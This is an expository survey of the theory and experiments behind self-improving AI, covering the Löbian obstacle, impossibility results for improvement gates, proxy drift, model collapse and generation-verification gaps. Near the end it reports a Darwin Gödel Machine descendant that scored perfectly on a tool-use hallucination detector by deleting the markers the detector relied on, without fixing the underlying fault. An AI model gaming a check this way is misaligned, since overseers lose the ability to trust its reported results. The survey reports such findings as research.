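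Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modification in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Consider an agent that acts only after proving that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The agent can't work out everything the successor will do, since a successor that predictable would be of little use. It could instead argue that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only on proofs of safety. But for each action, that argument requires the step from □*P* to *P*. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this step only for actions that it can already prove to be safe, so it must check every action itself or refuse to build the successor.

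If the axioms are true, the successor's proofs are correct and its actions are safe. But the agent cannot prove this from the same axioms, so it may reject harmless improvements. A Gödel machine has the same difficulty when the value of a new proof searcher depends on later rewrites that the machine can't examine in advance.

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let *T*₁ be the system *T* with the added assumption that proofs in *T* are correct, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent using *T*₁₀ can trust a successor that uses *T*₉. But the tenth successor has only *T*, so it cannot approve another successor in this way.

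Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss a construction in which every generation keeps the same axioms. The axioms and the goal contain an unspecified number κ, and the goal is to stay safe for κ steps. If the successor proves that an action achieves this goal, the agent may conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The agent has just checked one step itself, which brings the total back to κ, so the argument works for each new generation. The construction requires a goal that can be divided into steps.

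Another approach requires an agent to consider its successor's conclusions only probable, rather than certain. Research on the general problem continues. The project description *Seeking collaborators* calls a set of properties "tiling" if no self-modification will change them when predecessor and successor both have them. It connects this to the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another.

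### No gate accepts exactly the real improvements

Most automated gates use tests or another model's judgement instead of proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. They represent agents as programs. The gate is a program *V* that takes the current agent *p* and a candidate *q*, always halts, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject.

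Moser and colleagues choose a simple measure of quality. The true score *J*(*p*) is 1 if *p*, given the input 0, eventually halts and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only candidates with a higher score than the current agent, and *complete* if it accepts all such candidates. They prove that no gate that always halts can be both sound and complete.

To see why, let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so that *J*(*p*) = 0. For any given gate *V*, construct a candidate *q* that works as follows:

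1. Run *V*(*p*, *q*), the gate's own test of *q*.
2. Output 0 if the result is "accept", and output 1 if it is "reject".

The program *q* has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. If the gate accepts *q*, *q* outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects *q*, *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. Because the gate always halts, it must either accept or reject *q*.

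For example, suppose a gate runs each candidate program for 1,000 steps and accepts it if it has output 1 by then. When the gate tests *q*, *q* starts by running the same gate on itself. That takes more than 1,000 steps, so the gate rejects *q*. When *q* later runs without a time limit, it completes the test, the result is a rejection, and *q* outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

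The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and gives some behaviours higher scores than others, such as success on a set of tasks or expected reward in an environment. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate by predicting its decision.

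A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. The Gödel machine's gate is a more useful sound gate, provided that its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. Suppose *q* is known to output 1. Then *q* improves on *p* exactly when *p* never outputs 1, which may be because *p* runs forever. A program that listed all true improvements would therefore identify every program that never outputs 1. Running programs identifies the ones that do, so combining the two would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. But a program can list everything the proof gate would accept by going through all proofs, so the gate must miss some improvements. If it missed only finitely many, a program could add them to the list and make it complete, so it must miss infinitely many.

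This loss arises when the current agent's failure is hard to prove. If the current agent is already known to output 0, a record of the candidate running and outputting 1 proves an improvement under this simple score. Scores that depend on behaviour over unlimited time or on infinitely many inputs do not generally allow such a short proof.

### Why searching, randomness and secrecy do not help

A self-improving system may not need to judge every candidate correctly if it can find one that is an improvement. In the search version, the gate becomes a searcher that receives the current agent and the code of a program that generates proposals. If any proposal is an improvement, the searcher must return one that is. Otherwise it may return "none", but it must never return a proposal that isn't an improvement.

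Moser and colleagues show that every such searcher fails on some list with only one new program. The first proposal is *q*, and every later proposal is the current agent *p*, which scores 0. The program *q* runs the searcher on this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher chooses *q* and 1 otherwise. Choosing *q* is therefore wrong, and so is choosing *p*, because *p* is no better than itself. If the searcher answers "none", it misses *q*, which is then an improvement. Giving the searcher the generator's code does not help, because *q* can run the searcher on that code too.

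Randomizing the gate does not help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and gives the wrong answer with probability at most one third. Because it halts on every sequence of tosses, a deterministic program can go through all the relevant sequences, compute the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least one half. This program would be a perfect gate, which the theorem rules out.

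Keeping the gate's code secret can make an attack harder, because the proposer can't directly write the program *q* that defeats the gate. But *q* still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones. If the gate's internal state changes over time, the candidate that defeats it may change, but there still is one. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a human, because the human is not part of the program, so it leaves open whether human judgement works.

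### Bounded tests and proxy drift

The impossibility no longer holds if the gate only has to evaluate what happens within a fixed time. Let the score $J_T(p)$ be 1 if *p* outputs 1 within *T* steps, and 0 otherwise. The searcher runs the current agent for *T* steps, generates a fixed number of proposals under a separate time limit, runs each one for *T* steps, and returns the first that scores higher than the current agent. This search always finishes, returns only candidates that score higher, and finds a higher-scoring proposal if there is one.

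The program *q* is no longer a problem, because the searcher runs each candidate for *T* steps, so running the whole searcher takes longer than *T* steps. Any candidate that tries to run the searcher before answering runs out of time and scores 0. The time limits can depend on the agent and the proposals, as long as the searcher can compute them in advance.

Moser and colleagues extend this to agents that interact with an environment. They assume a fixed number of steps, finitely many actions and observations, a limit on computation per step, and computable rational rewards and probabilities. The searcher can then calculate the expected reward by going through every possible history. This calculation always ends, but it may take far too long. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there can be 10²⁰ histories.

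The bounded score is a proxy for the true one, and a series of updates can improve the proxy while making the agent worse. Moser and colleagues construct such a series for 2*k* tasks. The true score counts the tasks that the agent eventually solves, and the proxy counts those it solves within *T* steps. The starting program solves every task but waits for *T* + 1 steps before answering. Each update makes the program solve one task within *T* steps and stop solving another. With *k* = 3, there are six tasks, and three updates raise the proxy from 0 to 3 while lowering the true score from 6 to 3.

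| Updates accepted | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Abandoned | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In general, the proxy rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*, so the final agent solves half as many tasks as the original. This is worse than slow progress, and it happens even though every update passes the gate, the gate applies its test without error, and none of the programs tries to predict or deceive it.

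Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a longer time limit. In the example, testing with a limit just above the waiting time shows that the original program solves six tasks and the final one only three. But for any limit fixed in advance, the same construction with a longer wait produces a new series whose decline the tests do not detect. They do not determine how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

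The theorems are worst-case results about gates that must work for every program. The paper notes that they do not show that self-improvement is impossible or that gates for restricted tasks are useless. Its mathematical tools are classical, and it presents the formal model of a gated loop as its contribution. It also reports Lean checks of the two main impossibility theorems and the theorem on bounded tests.

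### How far a learner may expand its models

Even without time limits or self-reference, a gate may have too little data to identify an improvement. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that learn to predict labels from examples and can also change the set of models they learn with. The agent makes an edit only if it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility. But the utility may depend on a finite sample, such as the score on past data, so an edit with a correct proof can still make future predictions worse.

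The standard of successful learning here is distribution-free PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A set of models is learnable in this sense if, for any chosen accuracy and confidence, some finite number of examples is enough for a learner to come that close to the best model in the set with that confidence, whatever distribution the examples come from.

Whether this is possible depends on the set's capacity. For yes-or-no labels, capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each model labels points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 1 can give two points any combination of labels, but none can label three points plus, minus, plus, because each changes sign at most once. Their VC dimension is therefore 2, and for polynomials of degree *d* it is *d* + 1.

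If a set of models has finite VC dimension, the model that does best on the sample probably has an error rate close to the lowest in the set. The gap is at most on the order of the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, that is 0.1 for polynomials of degree 9. For degree 999 it is 1, which rules out nothing, since an error rate can't exceed 1. A polynomial of degree 999 can fit any labels on 1,000 distinct points, so a perfect score on them is no evidence about new points.

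If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough. For any sample size *m*, choose 2*m* points that the models can label in every possible way, and set each label by a coin toss. After *m* examples, at least half the points remain unseen, and the learner gets half of those wrong on average. Its expected error is therefore at least one quarter, although some model in the set makes no errors.

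Wang, Dorchen and Jin apply this to every set of models the agent can reach by modifying itself. Their theorem states that distribution-free learning guarantees hold after self-modification if and only if the union of these sets has bounded capacity. An agent loses the guarantee if it can raise the degree of its polynomials without limit whenever this improves its fit. Changing only the optimisation method preserves the guarantee, because the set of possible models stays the same.

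Limiting the capacity of each version of the agent is not enough by itself. Even if every version has only one possible model, and therefore a VC dimension of 0, the union still has infinite VC dimension when the agent's edits can lead to any model.

The proposed gate accepts an edit only if it improves the score on separate validation data by at least a margin τ and keeps the agent within a fixed family of models whose capacity is limited according to the amount of data. With a suitable τ, each accepted edit has a high probability of reducing the true error as well as the measured error.

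The margin has to allow for the number of edits the agent tries. Suppose it tests 1,000 useless edits on 100 yes-or-no examples, and each edit leaves it guessing at random. The best will get about 66 right by luck, so a gate that requires only a ten-point improvement over chance would accept it.

The theorem assumes that all the data come independently from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover agents whose behaviour changes what they observe. Wang, Dorchen and Jin also analyse one kind of modification at a time unless they can define the full set that several kinds reach together. An agent without a guarantee that covers every distribution can still learn well on a particular one. Large neural networks, for example, can often fit random labels perfectly and still predict well on real data. The theorem shows which guarantee these networks lack but doesn't predict how well they will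 perform.

### Reaching a limit and knowing it

Some self-improving systems reach the right answer in the limit but can't determine when they have reached it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) explains the difference using a classical idea called limit computation. Suppose a program gives a provisional yes-or-no answer to each question in every round, and changes its answer to each question only finitely many times. Its final answers then define a limit, even though the program never signals that an answer is final.

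Such a program can solve the halting problem in the limit. When asked whether another program halts, it runs that program for *t* steps in round *t*. It answers "no" until it sees the program halt and "yes" from then on. The answer changes at most once and is eventually correct for every program. But even after a billion rounds of "no", the program might still halt in the next one.

No procedure can compute, for each question, a round by which the answer is correct. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running it, going to that round and reading off the answer. Lu shows that the same argument rules out any general method for certifying that a convergent process has settled, even if the process changes each answer at most once. By the limit lemma, limit computation can answer exactly the questions that a computer with an oracle for the halting problem could answer.

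The Q-learning theorem likewise guarantees a limit but gives no stopping time. To know when to stop, a learner needs further information, such as a finite-time bound whose constants it can calculate.

Lu gives an example of this information. An agent asks a teacher about a rule on whole numbers and tries to determine when it no longer needs the teacher. It knows that the rule depends only on the last three binary digits, and that the answer is 1 if an odd number of certain digits are 1, but not which digits count. This leaves eight possible rules.

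Suppose the last two digits count. The teacher's answers for 3, 5 and 6 are then 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses only the third digit from the right gives the same answers, so the agent can't tell which rule is correct. The answer for 6 always follows from the other two, so asking about it adds nothing. If the agent instead asks about 3, 5 and 1, only one rule fits the answers, and the agent can answer correctly for every number without the teacher. It can be certain only because it knows that the eight rules are the only possibilities.

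Without such knowledge, an agent might stop once its predictions have stayed the same for a while. In Lu's experiments on larger problems of this kind, most inputs came from a small, common subset and 10% from the full range. A rule based on stable predictions stopped the agent while its error rate was still above the 2% limit in 193 of 600 trials (32%). When given a list of informative questions in advance, the agent learned the exact rule in every trial, using 8, 12 or 16 questions depending on the size of the problem.

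No general procedure can produce such a list for arbitrary programs. Suppose there are only two possible rules. One always answers 0, and the other answers 0 until a given program halts and 1 from then on. If we had a list of questions guaranteed to tell these rules apart whenever they differ, we could use it to determine whether the program ever halts.

Self-modification does not remove these limits. A single fixed interpreter can simulate an agent through all its changes, including changes to the part that makes improvements, so the agent as a whole can decide only questions that some ordinary program could decide with the same outside information. Lu emphasises that this does not limit practical improvement. For example, an agent that stores its answers can keep increasing the number of questions it answers quickly, without ever solving a problem that was uncomputable before.

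### Logical induction as a positive result

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor proved a positive limit theorem about a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. The reasoner updates these probabilities every day, while a separate process gradually lists the theorems of a fixed system of axioms.

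Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices in a betting market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A trader is an efficient program that buys and sells shares at these prices, using a strategy that varies continuously with them. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm that satisfies this condition, but it is far too slow for practical use.

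The condition implies that the price of every statement converges. If a price kept moving below 0.4 and above 0.6 forever, a trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high, gaining at least 0.2 per round without ever holding more than one share. The trader's profits would grow without limit, which the condition forbids. The same argument applies to any two fixed levels, so the price must approach a single number.

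The limiting price is 1 for every statement the axioms prove, 0 for every statement they disprove, and strictly between 0 and 1 for every other statement. The limiting prices are consistent as probabilities. For example, the prices of a statement and its negation add to 1.

The reasoner also comes to trust its later beliefs, in a sense that avoids Löb's theorem. Write $P_n(\varphi)$ for its probability for a statement φ on day *n*, and let *m* be a later day. Roughly, for large *n*,

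$$P_n\big(\varphi \;\big|\; P_m(\varphi) \ge p\big) \;\gtrsim\; p .$$

If the reasoner assumes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it already considers the statement at least about 90% likely. This holds for any sequence of statements, one for each day, that a program can generate efficiently, and any shortfall below 90% tends to zero as the days pass. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition $P_m(\varphi) \ge p$ with one that takes effect gradually over a narrow range of probabilities.

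Löb's theorem prevents a system from proving that all its own proofs are correct. The logical inductor treats its later beliefs as good evidence without proving them correct, and this approximate trust is consistent even for statements that refer to the reasoner itself. One such statement is "today's price for this statement is below 0.5". If the price were clearly below 0.5, the statement would be true and the price too low, and if it were clearly above, the statement would be false and the price too high. For a sequence of such statements, one for each day, the price tends to 0.5.

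The theorem is narrower than the problem Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed. The later reasoner runs the same algorithm for longer, so the theorem doesn't justify trusting a successor with different code. It also concerns only beliefs and doesn't show that an agent acting on them would choose well.

Convergence also has no useful rate. The condition on traders requires their profits to be finite but doesn't limit their size, so prices can be badly wrong for any finite length of time. No program can compute a rate that holds for every statement. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement, a day after which the statement's price stays within one third of its limit. Another program could then run the market until that day, read the price, and answer "true" if it is above one half and "false" otherwise. This procedure would always halt and would be right about every statement that the axioms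 prove or disprove, which no program can do.

But we can construct a program *q* that applies the procedure to the statement "*q* outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the answer is "true" and 1 if it is "false". Because *q* always halts, a record of its run proves or disproves the statement, and the procedure's answer is wrong in either case. The same construction shows that no gate can be perfect. The prices of particular statements may still settle quickly, but the reasoner cannot in general calculate how long to wait.

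## Experiments on models and agents that improve themselves

Some self-training loops converge to a model that has lost nearly everything it had learned. Suppose we draw 100 samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, fit a normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 new samples from the fit, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is 1% too low on average. The expected variance therefore falls by 1% each round, reaches about 0.37 after 100 rounds, and tends to 0.

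The variance in a typical run shrinks faster than this. Its median after 100 rounds is about 13% of the starting value, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but the variance in any single run still tends to 0 with probability 1.

The fitted mean drifts too. Under maximum likelihood, its typical distance from the true mean approaches 1, the standard deviation of the original data. The final model produces the same number every time, and that number is typically about as far from the true mean as a single random draw from the original distribution.

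Researchers call this decline model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

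### Replacing data and accumulating it

The outcome depends on what happens to the old data. The simplest case is estimating a mean when the variance is known to be 1. Each fit adds a random error whose variance is 1 divided by the sample size, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) identifies this error as the main cause of collapse. The table starts from *n* = 100 real samples and uses only generated data after that.

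| Data used in round *t* | Expected squared error of the mean | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| *n* samples from the latest model | *t*/*n* | 1.00 |
| *tn* samples from the latest model | (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*t*)/*n* | 0.052 |
| Twice as many samples as in the last round | (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)/*n*, below 2/*n* | 0.020 |
| All earlier data plus *n* new samples | (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/*n*, below 1.65/*n* | 0.016 |

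Doubling the sample each round keeps the error below twice its starting value, but the hundredth round would need about 6 × 10³¹ samples. Accumulating data keeps the error slightly lower with 10,000 samples in total. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found the same pattern in linear regression. The test error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when new data replaced the old, grew logarithmically when each round drew a larger sample from the latest model alone, and stayed bounded when data accumulated.

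Keeping every sample bounds the error but does not remove it, because later rounds cannot correct the error in the first 100 samples. If the loop at the start of this section had kept all its samples, the expected variance would have levelled off at about 98.4% of the true value, and the fitted mean would have settled slightly further from the truth than the first fit.

New real data can, even if the learner doesn't know which data are real. Earlier analyses either discarded old data or assumed that the learner could tell real samples from generated ones. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, drop both assumptions. Each new batch is a mixture of real samples and samples from the current fit, and the learner fits a normal distribution to everything collected so far. They prove that the fit converges to the true distribution if and only if

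$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the generated share of the new batch, $n_t$ is the size of the batch, and $N_{t+1}$ is the size of the whole collection once the batch is in it. With equal batches the fraction is about 1/*t*. Any fixed share of real data is then enough, even 1%. A share that shrinks like 1/log *t* is enough too, but with a share of 1/√*t* the sum is finite and the error never vanishes. The condition works like the requirement that Q-learning's step sizes add up to infinity, since the real data must keep enough total weight to outweigh any early mistake.

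The speed of convergence is also similar. If a constant fraction α of each batch is generated by the model, the average of the new batch has an expected error of α times the current error, just as the target in the one-state Q-learning example had γ times the error of the estimate. When α is above one half, the error of the mean shrinks roughly like $t^{-(1-\alpha)}$. With 90% generated data, reducing the error tenfold takes about 10¹⁰ times as many rounds. Turgeman and Tirer show that when less than half of each batch is generated, the mean converges as fast as it would with only real data, up to a constant factor.

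Detecting generated data can therefore greatly reduce error over any realistic number of rounds. Suppose each batch after the first contains 90 generated samples and 10 real ones. After 100 rounds, the expected squared error of the mean is about 0.008. If the learner could detect and discard the 8,910 generated samples, the 1,090 real ones would give an error of about 0.0009.

These theorems concern normal distributions, which have only a mean and a covariance to estimate. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using different shares of real data. They reported that the results agreed with the theory. No comparable criterion exists for a large neural network.

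### What a checker adds

Most developers who train on generated data filter it first. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, explain why filtering changes what repeated training converges to. Without a filter, the expected next model is the same as the current one, so the update is the identity map plus noise. Larger samples reduce the noise, but nothing moves the model toward the truth. A filter can turn the update into a contraction, but the fixed point is set by the filter's standard of correctness, whether or not that standard is accurate.

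Suppose, for example, that the true mean is 10 and the model generates values with variance 1 around its current estimate. The checker's estimate of the mean is 11, and it accepts any value between 9 and 13. With unlimited samples, a model that starts at 9 moves to 9.80, 10.16 and 10.39 in the first three rounds and eventually reaches 11. Its error falls from 1 to 0.16 in two rounds and then climbs back to 1, so an experiment that stopped after two rounds would show a large improvement that later rounds would undo.

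Yi and colleagues prove the general result for linear regression, where the model is a list of coefficients θ. If $\theta_c$ is the checker's own estimate and $n_j$ is the number of accepted samples in each direction in round *j*, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2 \;\le\; \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2 + \text{a noise term that vanishes as } n_j \to \infty,$$

for some ρ below 1. The proof uses inputs that the experimenter arranges along fixed perpendicular directions, and a checker that gives only yes-or-no verdicts. How strict the checker is affects the speed of convergence but not the limit.

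They then tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The generator started from 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, it produced new images, a separate network scored them for realism, and the generator trained on the top 10% for each digit. The researchers measured quality by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of real and generated images; lower is better. The best filtered model reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, quality deteriorated badly.

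The best checker was trained on 60,000 real images, so it passed on information that the generator had never seen. Checkers trained on fewer images gave smaller gains, and with some of them quality stopped improving early or got worse. In the language experiment, a small model wrote news summaries for 15 rounds and trained on the best eighth. The filter also supplied outside information, because it chose summaries by comparing them with human-written ones. Scores rose and then levelled off, while the model trained without the filter stayed near its initial score.

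### The gap between generating and verifying

Language models can also write many answers to each question, judge them, and train on those they accept. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 40 of 100 answers are right, and the model accepts 32 of those and 24 of the wrong ones, 57% of the accepted answers are right and the gap is 17 percentage points. Training should improve the model's accuracy by roughly the same amount, provided the model learns to imitate the accepted answers.

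Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from several families of models. These are some of their results for Qwen-2 models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

| Task | 7B accuracy | 7B gap | 72B accuracy | 72B gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 41.5% | 0.3 points |
| 4 by 4 Sudoku | 2.1% | −0.1 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A model that can't produce the answer to a trivia question can't recognise it either. Only the largest models benefited from checking their Sudoku solutions, even though confirming a solution is much easier than finding one. The smallest models also failed to improve at mathematics with nearly every checking method. With the methods that worked reliably, models trained with more computation achieved a larger fraction of the remaining possible improvement.

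Repeating the loop soon stopped helping. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models did not improve for longer. The example with 100 answers suggests why. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after training on the 56 accepted answers it produces only answers that it accepts. The next round of filtering removes nothing, and accuracy stays at 57%.

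The loop also narrowed the range of answers. Over the rounds, the chance that at least one answer was right rose when the models had a few attempts per question but fell when they had many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. In the first round, two models gained more than their gap because they learned the required answer format, so part of the apparent improvement did not come from judgement.

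*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes the slowdown with a simple model. It assumes that the gap between solving and verifying ability drives improvement, and that solving improves faster than verifying. Under these assumptions, the gap shrinks exponentially, and a larger initial gap leads to a better final solver. Exponential curves fit training runs on two mathematics benchmarks, but the exponential form follows from the assumptions and doesn't explain why the gap closes.

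When Song and colleagues used different models to generate and verify answers, the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, as the generator's mistakes became harder to spot. Combining verification methods also increased the gap. For one small model, two ways of asking for a verdict gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points separately, and accepting only answers that passed both gave a gap of 7.7 points.

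In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and find a similar pattern. The strongest improvements come from systems with proof checkers or program tests, and the weakest from those that rely on a model's own confidence. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. In one experiment they describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round was enough to restore progress. One exception they cite is a method that improved code generation by training a model on its own samples without any verifier, though they leave open how far such gains can go.

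### Sharpening and self-rewarding

Self-training without outside feedback can't create information, so any improvement must come from something the model already contains. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose one source in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. A model can easily compute the probability it gives to a particular answer, but finding its most probable answer can be computationally intractable. Training can do this search in advance by shifting probability toward answers that the model rates highly, a process they call sharpening.

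Their theorems use the logarithm of the model's own probability as the reward. Maximising this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model π, gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(y\mid x)\big) \;=\; \pi(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With β = 1, each update squares the probabilities and rescales them. Suppose a question has three possible answers and each new model supplies the reward for the next update.

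| Round | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 2 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

Accuracy nearly doubles if A is right but falls from 30% to under 2% if B is right, even though the loop works the same way in both cases. Sharpening therefore helps only where the model's most probable answer tends to be correct. This is often true in practice. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks by drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable, which often beat the usual method of picking the likeliest word at each step.

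Huang and colleagues' convergence result concerns a single round of training on the most probable of *N* sampled answers. As *N* and the number of prompts grow, the trained model approaches the sharpened one, provided the original model gives enough probability to its best answers. An answer with probability 0.001 needs about 2,300 samples for a 90% chance of appearing at least once. They show that this method is optimal in the worst case among those that sample a fixed number of answers per prompt, but adaptive sampling can do better. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can remove the need for the original model to give its best answers enough probability.

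Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study the repeated loop. They describe a model by its condition number κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. In the table above, κ falls from 2 to 1.52, then 1.16, then 1.02. κ can start far higher than 2, because a long answer has a low probability even if each word is likely. If the most likely answer has 100 words, each with probability 0.9, κ is about 38,000.

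For a single update with *n* training examples, they construct a hard case in which any method fails on a fraction of prompts of at least the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}} ,$$

where |Π| is the number of models the training could produce, and logarithmic factors are left out. Failure here means that the new model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most one half. For many rounds, they prove that the error shrinks like 1/√*n* and that the influence of the starting model fades exponentially, because the update contracts κ.

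This guarantee is much weaker than Q-learning's. Success in the theorem means that the model has become confident, and does not depend on whether its answers are correct. The contraction also acts on a single number. Every model that always answers a given prompt the same way has κ = 1, right or wrong, whereas the Bellman operator has only one fixed point.

The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. The set of possible models must contain the exact solution of the update. In every round, the top answer to every prompt must also keep a minimum probability and a minimum lead over the runner-up. The second condition covers models the loop hasn't produced yet, so it assumes some of the stability the theorem is meant to explain.

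### Chojecki's variance inequality

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, asks when one small update improves a model's true score on average. He writes the update as the direction of steepest improvement multiplied by an alignment factor ρ, plus noise from generating answers and noise from verifying them. With step size η, and a bound *L* on how sharply the score curves, a sufficient condition for an expected gain is

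$$\rho \;>\; \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2 + \frac{1}{\text{SNR}_G} + \frac{1}{\text{SNR}_V}\right).$$

The two signal-to-noise ratios are the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of the generation noise and by the variance of the verification noise. For example, if ρ = 1, η*L* = 0.1 and both ratios are 0.1, the right side is 1.05 and the condition fails. Raising the verification ratio to 1 lowers the right side to 0.6, which satisfies the condition.

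Chojecki concludes that developers should strengthen the verifier, and that a model that checks itself will usually stall because both roles have the same noise. But halving the step size in the example also satisfies the inequality, by lowering its right side to about 0.53. A small enough step satisfies it for any positive ρ and finite noise, so noise alone slows progress but doesn't prevent it.

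The proof assumes that the noise averages to zero and that any systematic error is negligible. It therefore does not cover the more serious problem with self-checking, which is that a model may consistently approve the same mistakes. No choice of step size can average away that bias. Yi and colleagues' checker, whose assumed mean was wrong, is an example.

The inequality also applies only to a single step and doesn't show that repeated steps converge. Near a maximum of the score the gradient shrinks, and if the noise doesn't shrink with it, both ratios tend to zero. A fixed step size then eventually violates the condition, and the theorem no longer guarantees any gain.

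### Agents that edit their own code

An agent can also improve while its language model stays fixed, by rewriting its scaffold, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and procedures for testing its work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this without the proof that the Gödel machine requires. It keeps an archive of agents and in each round picks a parent, favoring agents that score well on a benchmark and have few descendants. The parent studies records of its own failures, proposes a change and edits its code. If the resulting agent still works, the system tests it on the benchmark and adds it to the archive.

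After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems from public repositories, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files and a procedure for generating several solutions and choosing among them.

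The researchers ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so improvements to the agent could not improve the editing. In the other, the system built only on its latest version and kept no archive. Both scored lower than the full system, which is evidence that better agents also made better edits and that keeping versions that seemed unpromising was useful. The full experiment was expensive, so the researchers repeated it only a few times.

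At a success rate of 50% on 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so picking the luckiest of many agents could explain several points of the increase but is unlikely to explain 30. A more basic concern is that the benchmark may not measure programming ability accurately. The problems and their solutions are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training, and the tests can accept a faulty program or reject a correct one. Some of the gain may also be specific to these tasks, since each edit responds to failures on the benchmark.

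The archive did not protect the system from proxy drift. In a separate test, the researchers asked the system to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used its tools. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on, without fixing the fault.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, propose a general rule for such systems, which they call a stationarity dichotomy. It has two parts:

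- If quality has a fixed ceiling and every round raises its expected value, the gains must shrink to zero.
- If every round gains at least some fixed amount, quality grows without bound.

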